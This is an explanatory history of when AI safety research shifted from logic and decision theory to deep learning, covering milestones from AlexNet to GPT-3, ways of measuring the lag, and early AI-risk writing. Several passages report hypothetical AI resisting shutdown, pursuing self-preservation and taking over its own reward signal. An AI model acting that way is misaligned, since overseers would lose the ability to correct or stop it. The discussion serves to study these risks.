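# How long AI safety research took to turn to deep learning

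## The milestones and the safety field that met them

AI safety research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and cause no serious harm. Most of it now concerns neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People often date their rise to October 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Safety research already existed by then, but many of the research agendas it produced in 2014 and 2015 were about logic and decision theory, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should choose.

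Whether that was a delay, and how long it lasted, depends largely on which event we count from. Six results are plausible starting points: AlexNet (the ImageNet winner), DQN, AlphaGo, the transformer, GPT-2 and GPT-3. They span almost eight years and differ a good deal in kind, and someone who worried about powerful AI had more reason to notice some than others.

### How neural networks learn

A neural network's behaviour depends on many numerical weights. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and sends a number to the next layer. The last layer gives the answer, such as a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

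The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. A training program then shows the network an example and measures how far its answer was from the right one. For every weight, the program works out whether a small increase or decrease would shrink the error, and nudges the weight that way. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers beforehand, for example by labelling photographs of cats, but they don't tell the network what a cat looks like.

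In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, such as a rise in a game score. Training pushes it towards the actions that bring the most reward over time, without giving it the right answers. The method is older than deep learning and does not require a neural network.

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. The idea goes back decades, and it suits neural networks well because every text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label the data.

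### Six results, 2012 to 2020

The 2012 ImageNet contest gave entrants 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and tested their programs on new photographs. A program had five guesses per photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. According to the timetable in ImageNet (2012), entries closed on 30 September, participants received preliminary results on 8 October, and the full results came out on 13 October.

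Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built the winning network, later known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next team. The full results from ImageNet (2012) show that the 15.3% entry used extra training images. With only the supplied images the error was 16.4%, so the extra data explains little of the gap. The difference in method explains more. Rival teams had designed by hand the features their programs looked for, such as local edge patterns and colour statistics, and had trained a fairly simple classifier on top. AlexNet started from raw pixels, and its 60 million weights took about a week to train on two graphics processors. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) gives the best error of 2011 as 25.8%, so the 2012 runner-up had not improved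 on the previous year's winner.

AlexNet labelled pictures. DQN, short for deep Q-network, took actions. It came from the London company DeepMind, where Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play old video games from the screen image and the score alone. For each possible joystick action *a* in a situation *s*, the network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect from that action under the best play afterwards. The correct values satisfy an equation:

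*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [ *r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there, and *γ* discounts later rewards. Training nudges the network's estimate on the left towards the value on the right.

Earlier attempts to combine this method with neural networks had often been unstable, partly because successive moments of a game are so alike. DQN stored its past experience and trained on random samples from it, so successive training examples were less alike. Using the same design and settings for all seven games, it beat all previous methods on six and a human expert on three. This was new evidence about whether neural networks could learn a range of games by reinforcement learning. One had reached a superhuman level at backgammon this way about two decades earlier, but similar attempts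 at chess and Go went less well, and Mnih and colleagues report a widespread belief that the approach only worked in backgammon.

The preprint dates from December 2013. A fuller version appeared in *Nature* on 26 February 2015. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN now outperformed earlier methods in 43 of 49 games and reached over 75% of a professional player's level in more than half of the games. The fourteen months between the two papers matter for any measurement of lag, the time from a milestone to a response by safety researchers. An agenda from January 2015 would come thirteen months after the preprint but a month before the *Nature* paper.

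AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, played the board game Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can examine every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44.4%. They then had it play earlier versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to adjust its weights towards winning. They also trained a "value network" to estimate who would win, using another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. During a match AlphaGo searched ahead, as older Go programs did, and used the two networks to choose which moves to explore and evaluate the resulting positions.

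The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. AlphaGo also relied on search, an older technique, but deep learning probably deserves most of the credit. Without search, the policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, while the best earlier network had won 11%.

The AlphaGo milestone has three possible dates. The program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 on 5–9 October 2015, but the match was played behind closed doors (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*), so hardly anyone outside DeepMind could have responded to it. Silver and Hassabis announced the result on 27 January 2016, together with the paper, and noted that experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, 4–1 in a public match in Seoul between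 9 and 15 March 2016 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*). January seems the fairest date for a specialist, and March for someone who wanted to see the program beat a top player first.

The transformer, a neural network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (June 2017), got much less notice outside the field. Most earlier networks for language processed a sentence one word after another. The transformer instead uses "attention", a mechanism by which the processing of each word draws directly on the other words. The computer can then handle many words at once, which makes training faster. On a standard English-to-German test, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. This was more than 2 points above the best previous system, and training took 3.5 days on eight graphics processors. A safety researcher who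 read the paper in 2017 would have seen a better translation program. The transformer mattered more because of what others later built on it.

One of those systems was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could also answer questions, summarise and translate at a rudimentary level. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version, citing possible malicious use, so safety researchers elsewhere could read about the full model but not yet experiment on it.

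GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with much the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion against 1.5 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A user could put a few worked examples of a new task into the prompt, the text the model receives, and GPT-3 would often do the task correctly without any change to its weights. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this in-context learning. GPT-2 had shown traces of such generality. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which is based on a discussion among researchers, reports that they were struck that the new abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data.

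### The AI risk community in 2012

When AlexNet won, the people most concerned with the dangers of advanced AI belonged to the AI risk community, a small group of people and organisations that had worked since about 2000 on the danger of AI more capable than humans. Its oldest organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded on 27 July 2000. The institute's first stated mission was to create a "Friendly" AI that would improve itself. It later gave up trying to build advanced AI and turned to how to make such AI safe. It then became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) dates the new name to 2012, while the wiki page *Timeline of AI safety* (Timelines) places it in 2013 or later.

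The other main centre was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. AI was one of several subjects it studied. The field also included the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and an online community around LessWrong, a forum that began with Yudkowsky's blog posts. Money was scarce by later standards. Timelines lists two key funders for 2000 to 2012, the investor Peter Thiel and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, and dates MIRI's considerable growth to after 2012.

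The community's training and tools differed from those of the Toronto team. Burden describes how the community moved during the 2000s from futurist speculation to decision theory and Bayesian probability (a method for revising beliefs as evidence comes in), and he calls the work before 2014 largely theoretical. To turn to neural networks, people with this background would have had to learn a different field or hire people who knew it.

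Their central idea was an agent that maximises a utility function. A utility function *U* gives every possible outcome a number that represents how much the agent prefers it. The agent considers each available action, weighs the utility of every outcome by its probability given that action, and takes the action with the highest total:

expected utility of *a* = Σ *P*(outcome given *a*) × *U*(outcome)

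Bostrom's best-known illustration is an extremely capable agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence. It would turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and resist anyone who tried to stop it, since stopping would mean fewer paperclips. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would share certain "drives", including self-preservation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal.

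Researchers can do a good deal of work on such an agent with pen and paper. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI, for example, studied the problem of a shutdown button. An agent that assigns too little utility to being switched off will resist, while one that assigns too much has a reason to make its overseers press the button. If its designers try to strike an exact balance, Burden explains, the agent has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The argument applies whether the agent is a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or something nobody has yet invented. Bostrom, too, deliberately defined superintelligence without reference to how anyone might build it.

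This generality was attractive while nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, but it also meant that a breakthrough in one technique did not obviously call for new research. AlexNet classified photographs and pursued no goal in the world, so it hardly resembled the agent in the theory. DQN and AlphaGo came closer, because reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. But this training does not guarantee that the system represents a utility function and plans to maximise it. Burden makes the related point that people are generally intelligent without obviously maximising anything.

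A response in mid-2016 would come more than three and a half years after AlexNet, about five months after the AlphaGo paper, and nearly four years before GPT-3.

| Milestone | Date | What it did | Result | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 13 October 2012 (full contest results) | Recognised objects in photographs | 15.3% top-5 error; next team 26.2% | A deep network working from raw pixels clearly beat hand-designed features |
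| DQN | December 2013 (preprint); 26 February 2015 (*Nature*) | Played Atari games from the screen image | Beat earlier methods on 6 of 7 games, later on 43 of 49 | Deep learning and reinforcement learning worked together across many games |
| AlphaGo | 5–9 October 2015 (Fan Hui); 27 January 2016 (paper); 9–15 March 2016 (Lee Sedol) | Played Go | 5–0 against Fan Hui; 4–1 against Lee Sedol | First program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap |
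| Transformer | June 2017 | Translated text | 28.4 BLEU, over 2 points above the previous best | Attention replaced word-by-word processing and sped up training |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | Predicted and generated text | 1.5 billion weights; rudimentary translation, summaries and question answering | One language model did several tasks without training for each |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Predicted and generated text | 175 billion weights | Picked up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt |

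## How to define and measure the lag

Measuring the lag requires a start date and an end date, and people can disagree about both. The start date ranges from October 2012 to May 2020, depending on which milestone we use. The end date depends on which response we look for, such as a blog post, a research agenda or a grant, and on whose responses count. Some measures also need a threshold, because fields usually change subject gradually.

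Medical researchers have had the same trouble. A popular figure holds that research takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 studies of such delays and found that few were comparable. Three of their sources gave 17 years but measured different things. One added up average delays from separate studies, another traced research on newborn care back through four generations of cited papers, and the third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Morris and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement may come from citation indexes and memories not reaching back far enough to reveal much longer lags. They also caution that not every lag is waste. Doctors widely used the drug lidocaine as a preventive treatment in heart attacks for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

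### Four lags

The first-mention lag is the time from a milestone until a safety text treats the new technique as relevant to safety:

first-mention lag = date of the first such text − date of the milestone

The time from a deep learning milestone to the first text on the dangers of neural networks shows whether anyone noticed, but it shows little about the field as a whole. It depends on a single text, so a more thorough search can only shorten it. It can also be negative, if someone wrote about those dangers before the milestone.

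The agenda lag is the time until someone publishes a safety research agenda that focuses on neural networks. An agenda is a stronger sign than a mention because it proposes work. Some agendas will be borderline, such as one about machine learning in general whose problems apply to neural networks but aren't specific to them.

The majority lag is the time until more than half of some quantity, such as papers, posts, money or staff, concerns neural networks. If *n*(*t*) is the total in year *t* and *n*_NN(*t*) is the part that concerns neural networks, the share is:

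*s*(*t*) = *n*_NN(*t*) / *n*(*t*)

majority lag = first *t* with *s*(*t*) above 0.5 − date of the milestone

Finally, the excess lag compares safety research with mainstream AI research:

excess lag = safety research's lag − mainstream AI research's lag

Both lags start from the same milestone, so the excess lag is the same whether that milestone is AlexNet or AlphaGo. This makes it the most useful of the four for judging whether safety researchers were unusually slow, provided that we measure both groups the same way. Comparing safety researchers' forum posts with AI researchers' journal papers would mostly measure how long journals take to publish.

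### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a forum where people discuss AI safety.

| Year | All posts | Posts on neural networks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 105 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 2013 | 120 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 2014 | 160 | 20 | 0.13 |
| 2015 | 220 | 50 | 0.23 |
| 2016 | 280 | 80 | 0.29 |
| 2017 | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |
| 2018 | 320 | 150 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | 350 | 190 | 0.54 |
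| 2020 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |

The share of the forum's posts that are about neural networks is a better measure of the lag than their number, because the forum was growing. The number increased tenfold between 2012, the year of AlexNet, and 2015, but more than three quarters of the posts in 2015 were about something else. The share didn't pass one half until 2019.

The majority lag is then seven years from AlexNet, three from AlphaGo, zero from GPT-2 and minus one from GPT-3. With a threshold of one quarter instead of one half, the lag from AlexNet would be four years. Yearly totals also make the lag imprecise, because 2019 began a little over six years after AlexNet's win and ended a little over seven years after it.

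The number of posts on other subjects fell only from 200 in 2016 to 160 in 2019, while posts on neural networks rose from 80 to 190. Most of the early members could have kept writing about their old subjects while newcomers wrote about neural networks, and a majority lag can't distinguish this from early members changing their minds.

In real data too, the number of papers on a topic can grow faster than their share of all papers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the number on safety grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. Their share of all accepted papers grew only about 13-fold, because the conferences were growing too.

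The choice of texts matters at least as much as the method of calculating the lag. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) saw an apparent steep fall in safety preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) after 2019. They suspected that their collection had missed recent papers, and the fall disappeared when they added more using a classifier. Their other main source, the Alignment Forum, opened only in 2018, after four of the six milestones. They also found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in preprints, so counting forum posts may well show a later turn to neural networks than counting preprints.

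The *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a successor to an earlier collection, includes only selected posts from LessWrong. If the people who chose them preferred posts that still seemed relevant years later, the dataset would over-represent early posts on neural networks, and the measured lag would be too short.

### Mistakes in sorting the texts

To calculate a share, someone has to decide which texts concern neural networks. Careful reading by people is probably the most reliable method, but it is slow. A keyword search takes seconds but makes more mistakes, because "network" may refer to a computer network or a group of friends, and a post about GPT-3 may never use the words "neural network". A language model can read thousands of abstracts and take context into account. Silva used one because "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up images.

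Two numbers describe how well any such method works. Its recall, *r*, is the fraction of neural-network texts that it correctly flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the fraction of other texts that it flags by mistake. The share it reports is therefore a mixture:

*s*_obs = *r* × *s*_true + *f* × (1 − *s*_true)

Solving for the true share gives:

*s*_true = (*s*_obs − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judgements made by language models.

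Suppose a keyword search of the invented posts from 2016 has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. It finds 64 of the 80 posts on neural networks and wrongly flags 20 of the other 200, so the measured share is 84 out of 280, or 0.30. The correction gives (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 0.29, which is the true share. The correction is small here because the 16 missed posts nearly cancel out the 20 wrongly flagged ones.

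Search errors can shift the measured date when the true share is near 50%. In 2019 the search would flag 168 of 350 posts, or 48%, although the true share is 54%. The flagged share would not pass 50% until 2020, a year too late. Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected share is too high when the true share is low and too low when it is high. With this search's error rates, the change from too high to too low comes at a true share of one third.

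The error rates are estimates based on texts that people have labelled. If people had labelled 100 posts of each kind, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 for the 2016 share, however many posts the search covered. The intervals for 2018 and 2019 would both include one half, so we couldn't tell from the data in which year the share first passed one half. The uncertainty grows when recall is not much higher than the false-positive rate, because the correction then divides by a small number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable in such cases.

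Keyword searches can greatly overcount safety papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested a list of safety keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers. The keywords matched about 91% of the safety papers, but also 41% of the others. At those rates, if 5% of the papers in a collection concerned safety, the keywords would match about 44% of the collection. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model check every paper that matched their safety or ethics keywords. On a sample of 120 of its decisions, it agreed with one human annotator 91% of the time and with the other 94%.

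The correction also requires the error rates to be the same in the labelled papers as in the full collection, and theirs evidently were not. Fewer than 12% of the 102,329 papers in their collection matched any keyword, so the false-positive rate there must have been far below the 41% found in the labelled papers, which were evidently harder to sort. The correction remains valid if only the share of neural-network work differs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers, lists constant error rates as an assumption.

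This assumption is doubtful for a study that runs from 2012 to 2020. A search for "neural network" and "deep learning" would miss later posts that mention only language models, so its recall would fall over time and deep learning would seem to reach a majority later than it did. Labelling a sample from every year would fix this, but it would not resolve disagreement about definitions. Silva's definition of safety is narrower than Roytburg and Miller's, which includes robustness and explainability, and there is no formula for deciding which is right.

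### What each kind of record dates

Blog and forum posts follow attention most closely. According to *Slow, slow, quick, quick, slow* (2023), a study of online attention to research, tweets about an article accumulate within a few days. Blogs and news also respond quickly, while policy documents and Wikipedia are slow. This evidence concerns reactions to published papers, though, and a long forum essay with its own argument may take months to write.

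Papers appear after the work they describe. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer reviewed journals*, found an average delay of 9 months between submission and publication in chemistry and 18 months in business and economics. More time can pass before submission. In one study of AIDS trials that Morris and colleagues cite, the median was 1.4 years from the end of a trial to the first submission and another 0.8 years to publication. A preprint avoids the journal's delay, which is why DQN has a 2013 date for its preprint and a 2015 date for its journal paper, but even a preprint appears only after the research is done.

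Grants reflect decisions people made some time before the award. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a grant competition in 2015. According to *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016), the institute published its call on 22 January, and initial proposals were due on 1 March. It announced the awards on 1 July and paid them out on 1 September, and the multi-year grants ran until August 2018. A paper from the last months of such a grant could go back to an idea more than three years old.

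A job advertisement shows what work an employer intends to do. The employer has usually chosen the subject and found the money before advertising, but the post may stay empty, or the new employee may work on something else.

We can't subtract a standard delay from each kind of record, because the order in which records respond varies by topic. Shi, Nallapati and colleagues, in *Who Leads Whom*, compared about 17,000 computer science grants from the US National Science Foundation with about 471,000 papers, mostly from 1991 to 2008. They estimated each topic's share of the grants and of the papers in every year, then shifted one curve in time until its rises and falls best matched the other's. Grants came three years before papers on neural networks, but two years after them on security and cryptography. Across all 150 topics, papers trailed grants in 67, led them in 49 and kept about the same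 pace in 34.

### What came after and what came because

Suppose one of the awards of 1 July 2015 had been for work on neural networks. It would have come four months after DQN appeared in *Nature*, but that gap would probably not show how quickly the applicant responded to the paper. Initial proposals were due three days after it came out, so the applicant had very likely planned the project already. The 2013 preprint could still have prompted the project.

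Later responses are harder to attribute to one milestone because more milestones precede them. An agenda from 2017 follows AlexNet, DQN and AlphaGo, and measuring its lag from AlphaGo alone would assume that the other two had no effect. The milestones and the response may also share a cause, such as cheaper computing power, which helped make large neural networks possible and would have made safety experiments on them easier. New funding could also have brought in researchers trained in machine learning even if no program had won at Go.

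Better evidence would be an author who cites the milestone as a reason, or dated drafts that show a change of plan soon after it. A sudden break in a trend would also help. In the invented forum, the share of posts on neural networks was already rising before AlphaGo and kept rising at a broadly similar pace afterwards. These posts became the majority three years after AlphaGo, but there is no particular reason in the figures to think that AlphaGo caused this.

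## What AI risk writing said about neural networks before 2016

Writers in the AI risk community discussed neural networks before AlexNet, mostly to criticise them. People still argue about what the criticism meant, and often confuse three claims: that neural networks will never lead to advanced AI, that they won't do so soon, and that they will do so but nobody will be able to make the result safe. Anyone who believes the first claim can ignore neural networks, but the third is a good reason to worry about them, though not necessarily to study them, since it may be better to build AI another way.

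Some authors ignored neural networks or mentioned them only in passing. Others warned against them, treated them as a likely route to advanced AI, or proposed research on them, and a few did more than one of these.

### Yudkowsky before AlexNet

In a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. Some researchers had expected a network to be "intelligent" once they trained it by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight affects the error, but they could not explain why it would be. He contrasted them with civil engineers, who can promise that a bridge will hold 30 tons because they choose designs whose strength they can calculate.

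He accepted that researchers could build AI without understanding it. In one of his paths to catastrophe, they would keep adding algorithms that worked until the combination was intelligent, with nobody knowing how, much as natural selection produced humans. They would then assume, on weak grounds, that it was friendly.

In the chapter, published in 2008, Yudkowsky also criticised neural networks on safety grounds. He called them opaque, because their users can't tell how they reach decisions, and thought this would be hard to change. His plan for a Friendly AI required a system that could rewrite itself many times and keep exactly the same goal. Nobody could check that the goal had survived a rewrite without being able to find it among the network's weights. He feared that the field would end up with mature, powerful techniques that people could combine into an unfriendly AI but could not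 use for a friendly one without redoing about thirty years of research.

His blog posts from the same year were more dismissive. The best known is *Logical or Connectionist AI?* ("connectionist" is an older word for neural-network research), dated 17 November 2008 in MinibearRex's (2012) LessWrong repost. Yudkowsky complained that people had been promoting neural networks as a revolutionary idea for thirty years without producing real AI, but added that this record alone did not justify any particular conclusion. He also wrote that backpropagation worked well on a wide range of problems, and that a neural network was in one way easier to analyse than a program full of hand-typed logical statements, because more of the thinking happened inside the computer, where someone could look at it. He did rule out the older, logic-based kind of AI, which he believed would not become generally intelligent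 even on a computer the size of the moon. In the comments, though, he described himself as no fan of neurons.

In a sequel, *Failure by Analogy* (2008), he attacked the argument that neural networks should become intelligent because they resemble the brain. He observed that an earthworm's brain is also made of neurons working in parallel, and that a network trained by backpropagation resembles a biological brain only superficially. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't rule out neural networks succeeding for some other reason.

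### From a passing mention to a warning about deep learning

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, and Anna Salamon, discusses when advanced AI might arrive and what could follow. Muehlhauser's announcement, *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, linked to a preprint from 31 March 2012, more than six months before AlexNet's win. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed better hardware, larger datasets and ideas from neuroscience among the things that might speed up AI, and gave neural networks as an example of a neuroscience idea that had already brought progress. But they gave neural networks little space and did not connect them to any particular safety problem.

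Muehlhauser did make that connection on 25 August 2013, in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He was summarising a view he took to be common among people who build systems whose failure could kill someone. On this view, testing a system as a "black box", by watching only its outputs, gives some confidence in it, and people have more ways to check it if they can also read how it works. Unfortunately, many of the most capable AI methods are among the hardest to read.

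He used neural networks as his main example within machine learning. Most of his evidence came from engineers, some of whom had made the point long before. For instance, he quoted Rodvold, who wrote in 1999 that inspecting a network's weights gives developers little idea why it produced a particular result. He also quoted Bostrom and Yudkowsky's comparison of neural networks with decision trees, which classify something using a series of explicit questions about it. An auditor may be able to follow why a decision tree made a judgement, but may find a complicated neural network nearly impossible to understand.

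Muehlhauser gave deep learning about two sentences. He called it another popular technique and wrote that it, too, tended not to be transparent. He introduced it as if it were separate from neural networks but similarly inspired by the brain. A reader in 2013 would have had no reason from the passage to think deep learning was more important than the other methods he covered, including evolutionary algorithms and logic.

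He recommended investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque methods more transparent. He described work on extracting readable rules from trained neural networks so that engineers could analyse the rules for safety, but judged this work still primitive. A footnote covered the technique of searching for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit. If the unit responds most to an image of an edge at a certain angle, it has probably learned to detect such edges. Safety researchers later did a great deal of this kind of work, but in 2013 it was one possibility in a survey, with no project or person assigned to it.

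Muehlhauser also doubted parts of the common view. A logical system with 200 rules may be easy to read, but he asked whether one with 100,000 rules would be any clearer than a statistical model with 100,000 parts. If not, avoiding neural networks would help less than it seemed to.

### An argument about machine learning in October 2013

Two months later Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three outsiders who had doubts about MIRI's plans: Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give; Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of the meeting. It is some of the best evidence of what MIRI expected, because the visitors pressed for reasons.

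Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, thought the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", meaning a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. He expected this route to get there first if nobody intervened. He compared the situation with autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees choose a different architecture from the one they would use just to get the job done. MIRI wanted to work on the kind of architecture that someone would choose with safety in mind from the beginning, and it was running workshops on mathematical logic.

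Yudkowsky didn't know of any technique that could turn a powerful AI "built of arbitrary stuff" into a friendly one, and he thought it was too optimistic to count on finding such a technique. Individual parts might be reusable, but he doubted that a safe design could be fitted over a large AI that had already been built without regard to safety.

Amodei tested this with an example. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system as good as the human visual cortex inside a Friendly AI, if Google built one, perhaps within 10 or 20 years, using statistical methods like those of neural networks. Yudkowsky first asked whether the system worked the way the brain does. If so, he thought it much more likely to generalise to other tasks, since most of the cortex may be doing roughly the same thing. If it was only a vision system, with a well-understood algorithm adjusting a separate set of learned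 numbers, he was basically happy to include it. He objected far more to systems that learned how to act, especially if they could change their own code. Even for those systems, he called existing machine learning fine at its present level of power, but said he would be much more worried about the same algorithms on a moon-sized computer.

Much of the disagreement was about testing. Suppose a program passes 1,000 tests, and the next case comes from the same source, independently of the others. If we start out treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, a standard result gives:

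probability that the next case fails = 1 / (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.1%

Yudkowsky accepted guarantees that apply when new cases come from the same source as the tests. But he worried that behaviour that had worked 10,000 times in simulation could still fail the first time it mattered, because an AI that had become much more intelligent would face situations unlike any of its tests.

Steinhardt replied that such a fragile system would not work well, so trying to build capable AI would also produce a good deal of robustness. Yudkowsky offered humans as a counterexample. Human brains evolved for ancestral conditions and work well enough to build a civilisation, but they go wrong in new conditions, such as when people encounter high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt thought people don't go *that* haywire, and the two did not resolve their disagreement.

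They also disagreed about when safety work has to happen. Steinhardt argued that the more technical research was done on safety, the later in the process developers could add it. Building it in from the start would need the least research, but someone would have to persuade the developers to do it. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because nobody could interpret its perceptual parts. Neither visitor shared MIRI's premise that a system built largely from machine learning was a poor place to begin, and both later worked on the safety of such systems.

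### Bostrom's book and the first agendas

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, seven months after the DQN preprint. His history of AI included neural networks among the methods that revived optimism in the 1990s because they handled unexpected input better than hand-written rules did. He also wrote that a system meant to reach general intelligence would need learning at the core of its design. But the book did not present deep learning as the obvious route to superintelligence. AI was only one of the routes Bostrom considered, alongside emulating a human brain in software, enhancing human biology, connecting brains to computers, and improving networks of people and machines.

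Two of Bostrom's warnings bear on deep learning. He thought that "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without its builders fully understanding the result, might be especially unsafe. He also argued against using reinforcement learning to give a very capable AI its goals, because an agent that becomes able to control its own reward signal may do that instead of its task. DQN was a reinforcement learning agent, though far too weak for this problem to arise in the form Bostrom had in mind.

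In December 2014, MIRI published its technical research agenda, in which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein proposed six topics. Four were about reasoning: how an agent should model a world that it is itself part of, how it should choose between actions, how it should assign probabilities to logical statements it hasn't yet worked out, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The other two were designing agents that let people correct them and teaching agents what people value.

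None of the six topics was specifically about neural networks. Value learning came closest, since it involved learning from data, but Soares and Fallenstein posed the problem in a form that applied to almost any learning system. They also wanted a theoretical understanding of why anyone should be confident in a system, even if it seemed to behave well in practice. The networks of the time could not meet that standard.

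A broader list of research priorities appeared a few weeks later, alongside an open letter. Attendees of a Future of Life Institute conference in January 2015 contributed to the list. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the version published in *AI Magazine*, reports nearly 7,000 signatures on the letter. Stuart Russell was a co-author of the leading AI textbook, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was among those who gave feedback, so the list came from a wider group than MIRI's agenda.

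Russell and colleagues credited recent successes in speech recognition and image classification to statistical learning, together with more data and processing power, and did not use the term "deep learning". They discussed neural networks under the heading of verification, which means proving that a system has some desired property. A few researchers had worked on verifying neural networks before AlexNet, and much remained to be done before anyone could be confident that a learning agent would meet its specification in realistic conditions.

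They explained the difficulty with reference to a type of guarantee called "probably approximately correct". It promises that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the trained program's error rate will be no more than *ε*. In the simplest textbook case, where the program makes no mistakes on its training examples, the number of examples *m* has to satisfy:

*m* ≥ [ ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*) ] / *ε*

Here *N* is the number of different programs that training could produce. For AlexNet's 60 million weights, stored in 32 bits each, ln *N* is about 1.3 billion. The formula would require about 13 billion photographs, roughly 11,000 times as many as the contest supplied, to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with 95% probability. AlexNet worked far better than such a formula could guarantee, which left anyone who wanted a proof with very little to use. The guarantee also assumes that future examples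 come from the same source as the training examples, which Yudkowsky had refused to assume for a superintelligent system.

Russell and colleagues proposed research on this second problem as well. They wanted to know how a system's learned version of a human concept would generalise, or fail to, in radically new situations. If some concepts proved reliable, developers might use them to define an AI's tasks and limits. Little work existed, they wrote, and both theory and experiments could be useful. The proposal fits neural networks very well, although they stated it for machine learning in general. They listed it with several of MIRI's topics, citing Soares and Fallenstein, and with research on law, unemployment and autonomous weapons. This was hardly an agenda about neural networks, but someone who wanted to study their safety in 2015 could have cited it in support.

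In a June 2015 blog essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt argued to other machine learning researchers that the systems they were already building shared some safety problems with much more capable future ones. Both might pursue a badly chosen objective, or fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Researchers could therefore start on these problems with familiar methods, without first accepting any particular view of superintelligence.

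Paul Christiano also moved toward machine learning. At the time of the October 2013 meeting, he was developing results in mathematical logic from a MIRI workshop. By 2015 he was writing blog posts about how to keep control of AI systems trained with supervised and reinforcement learning. Research agendas devoted to machine learning safety appeared from 2016 onward.

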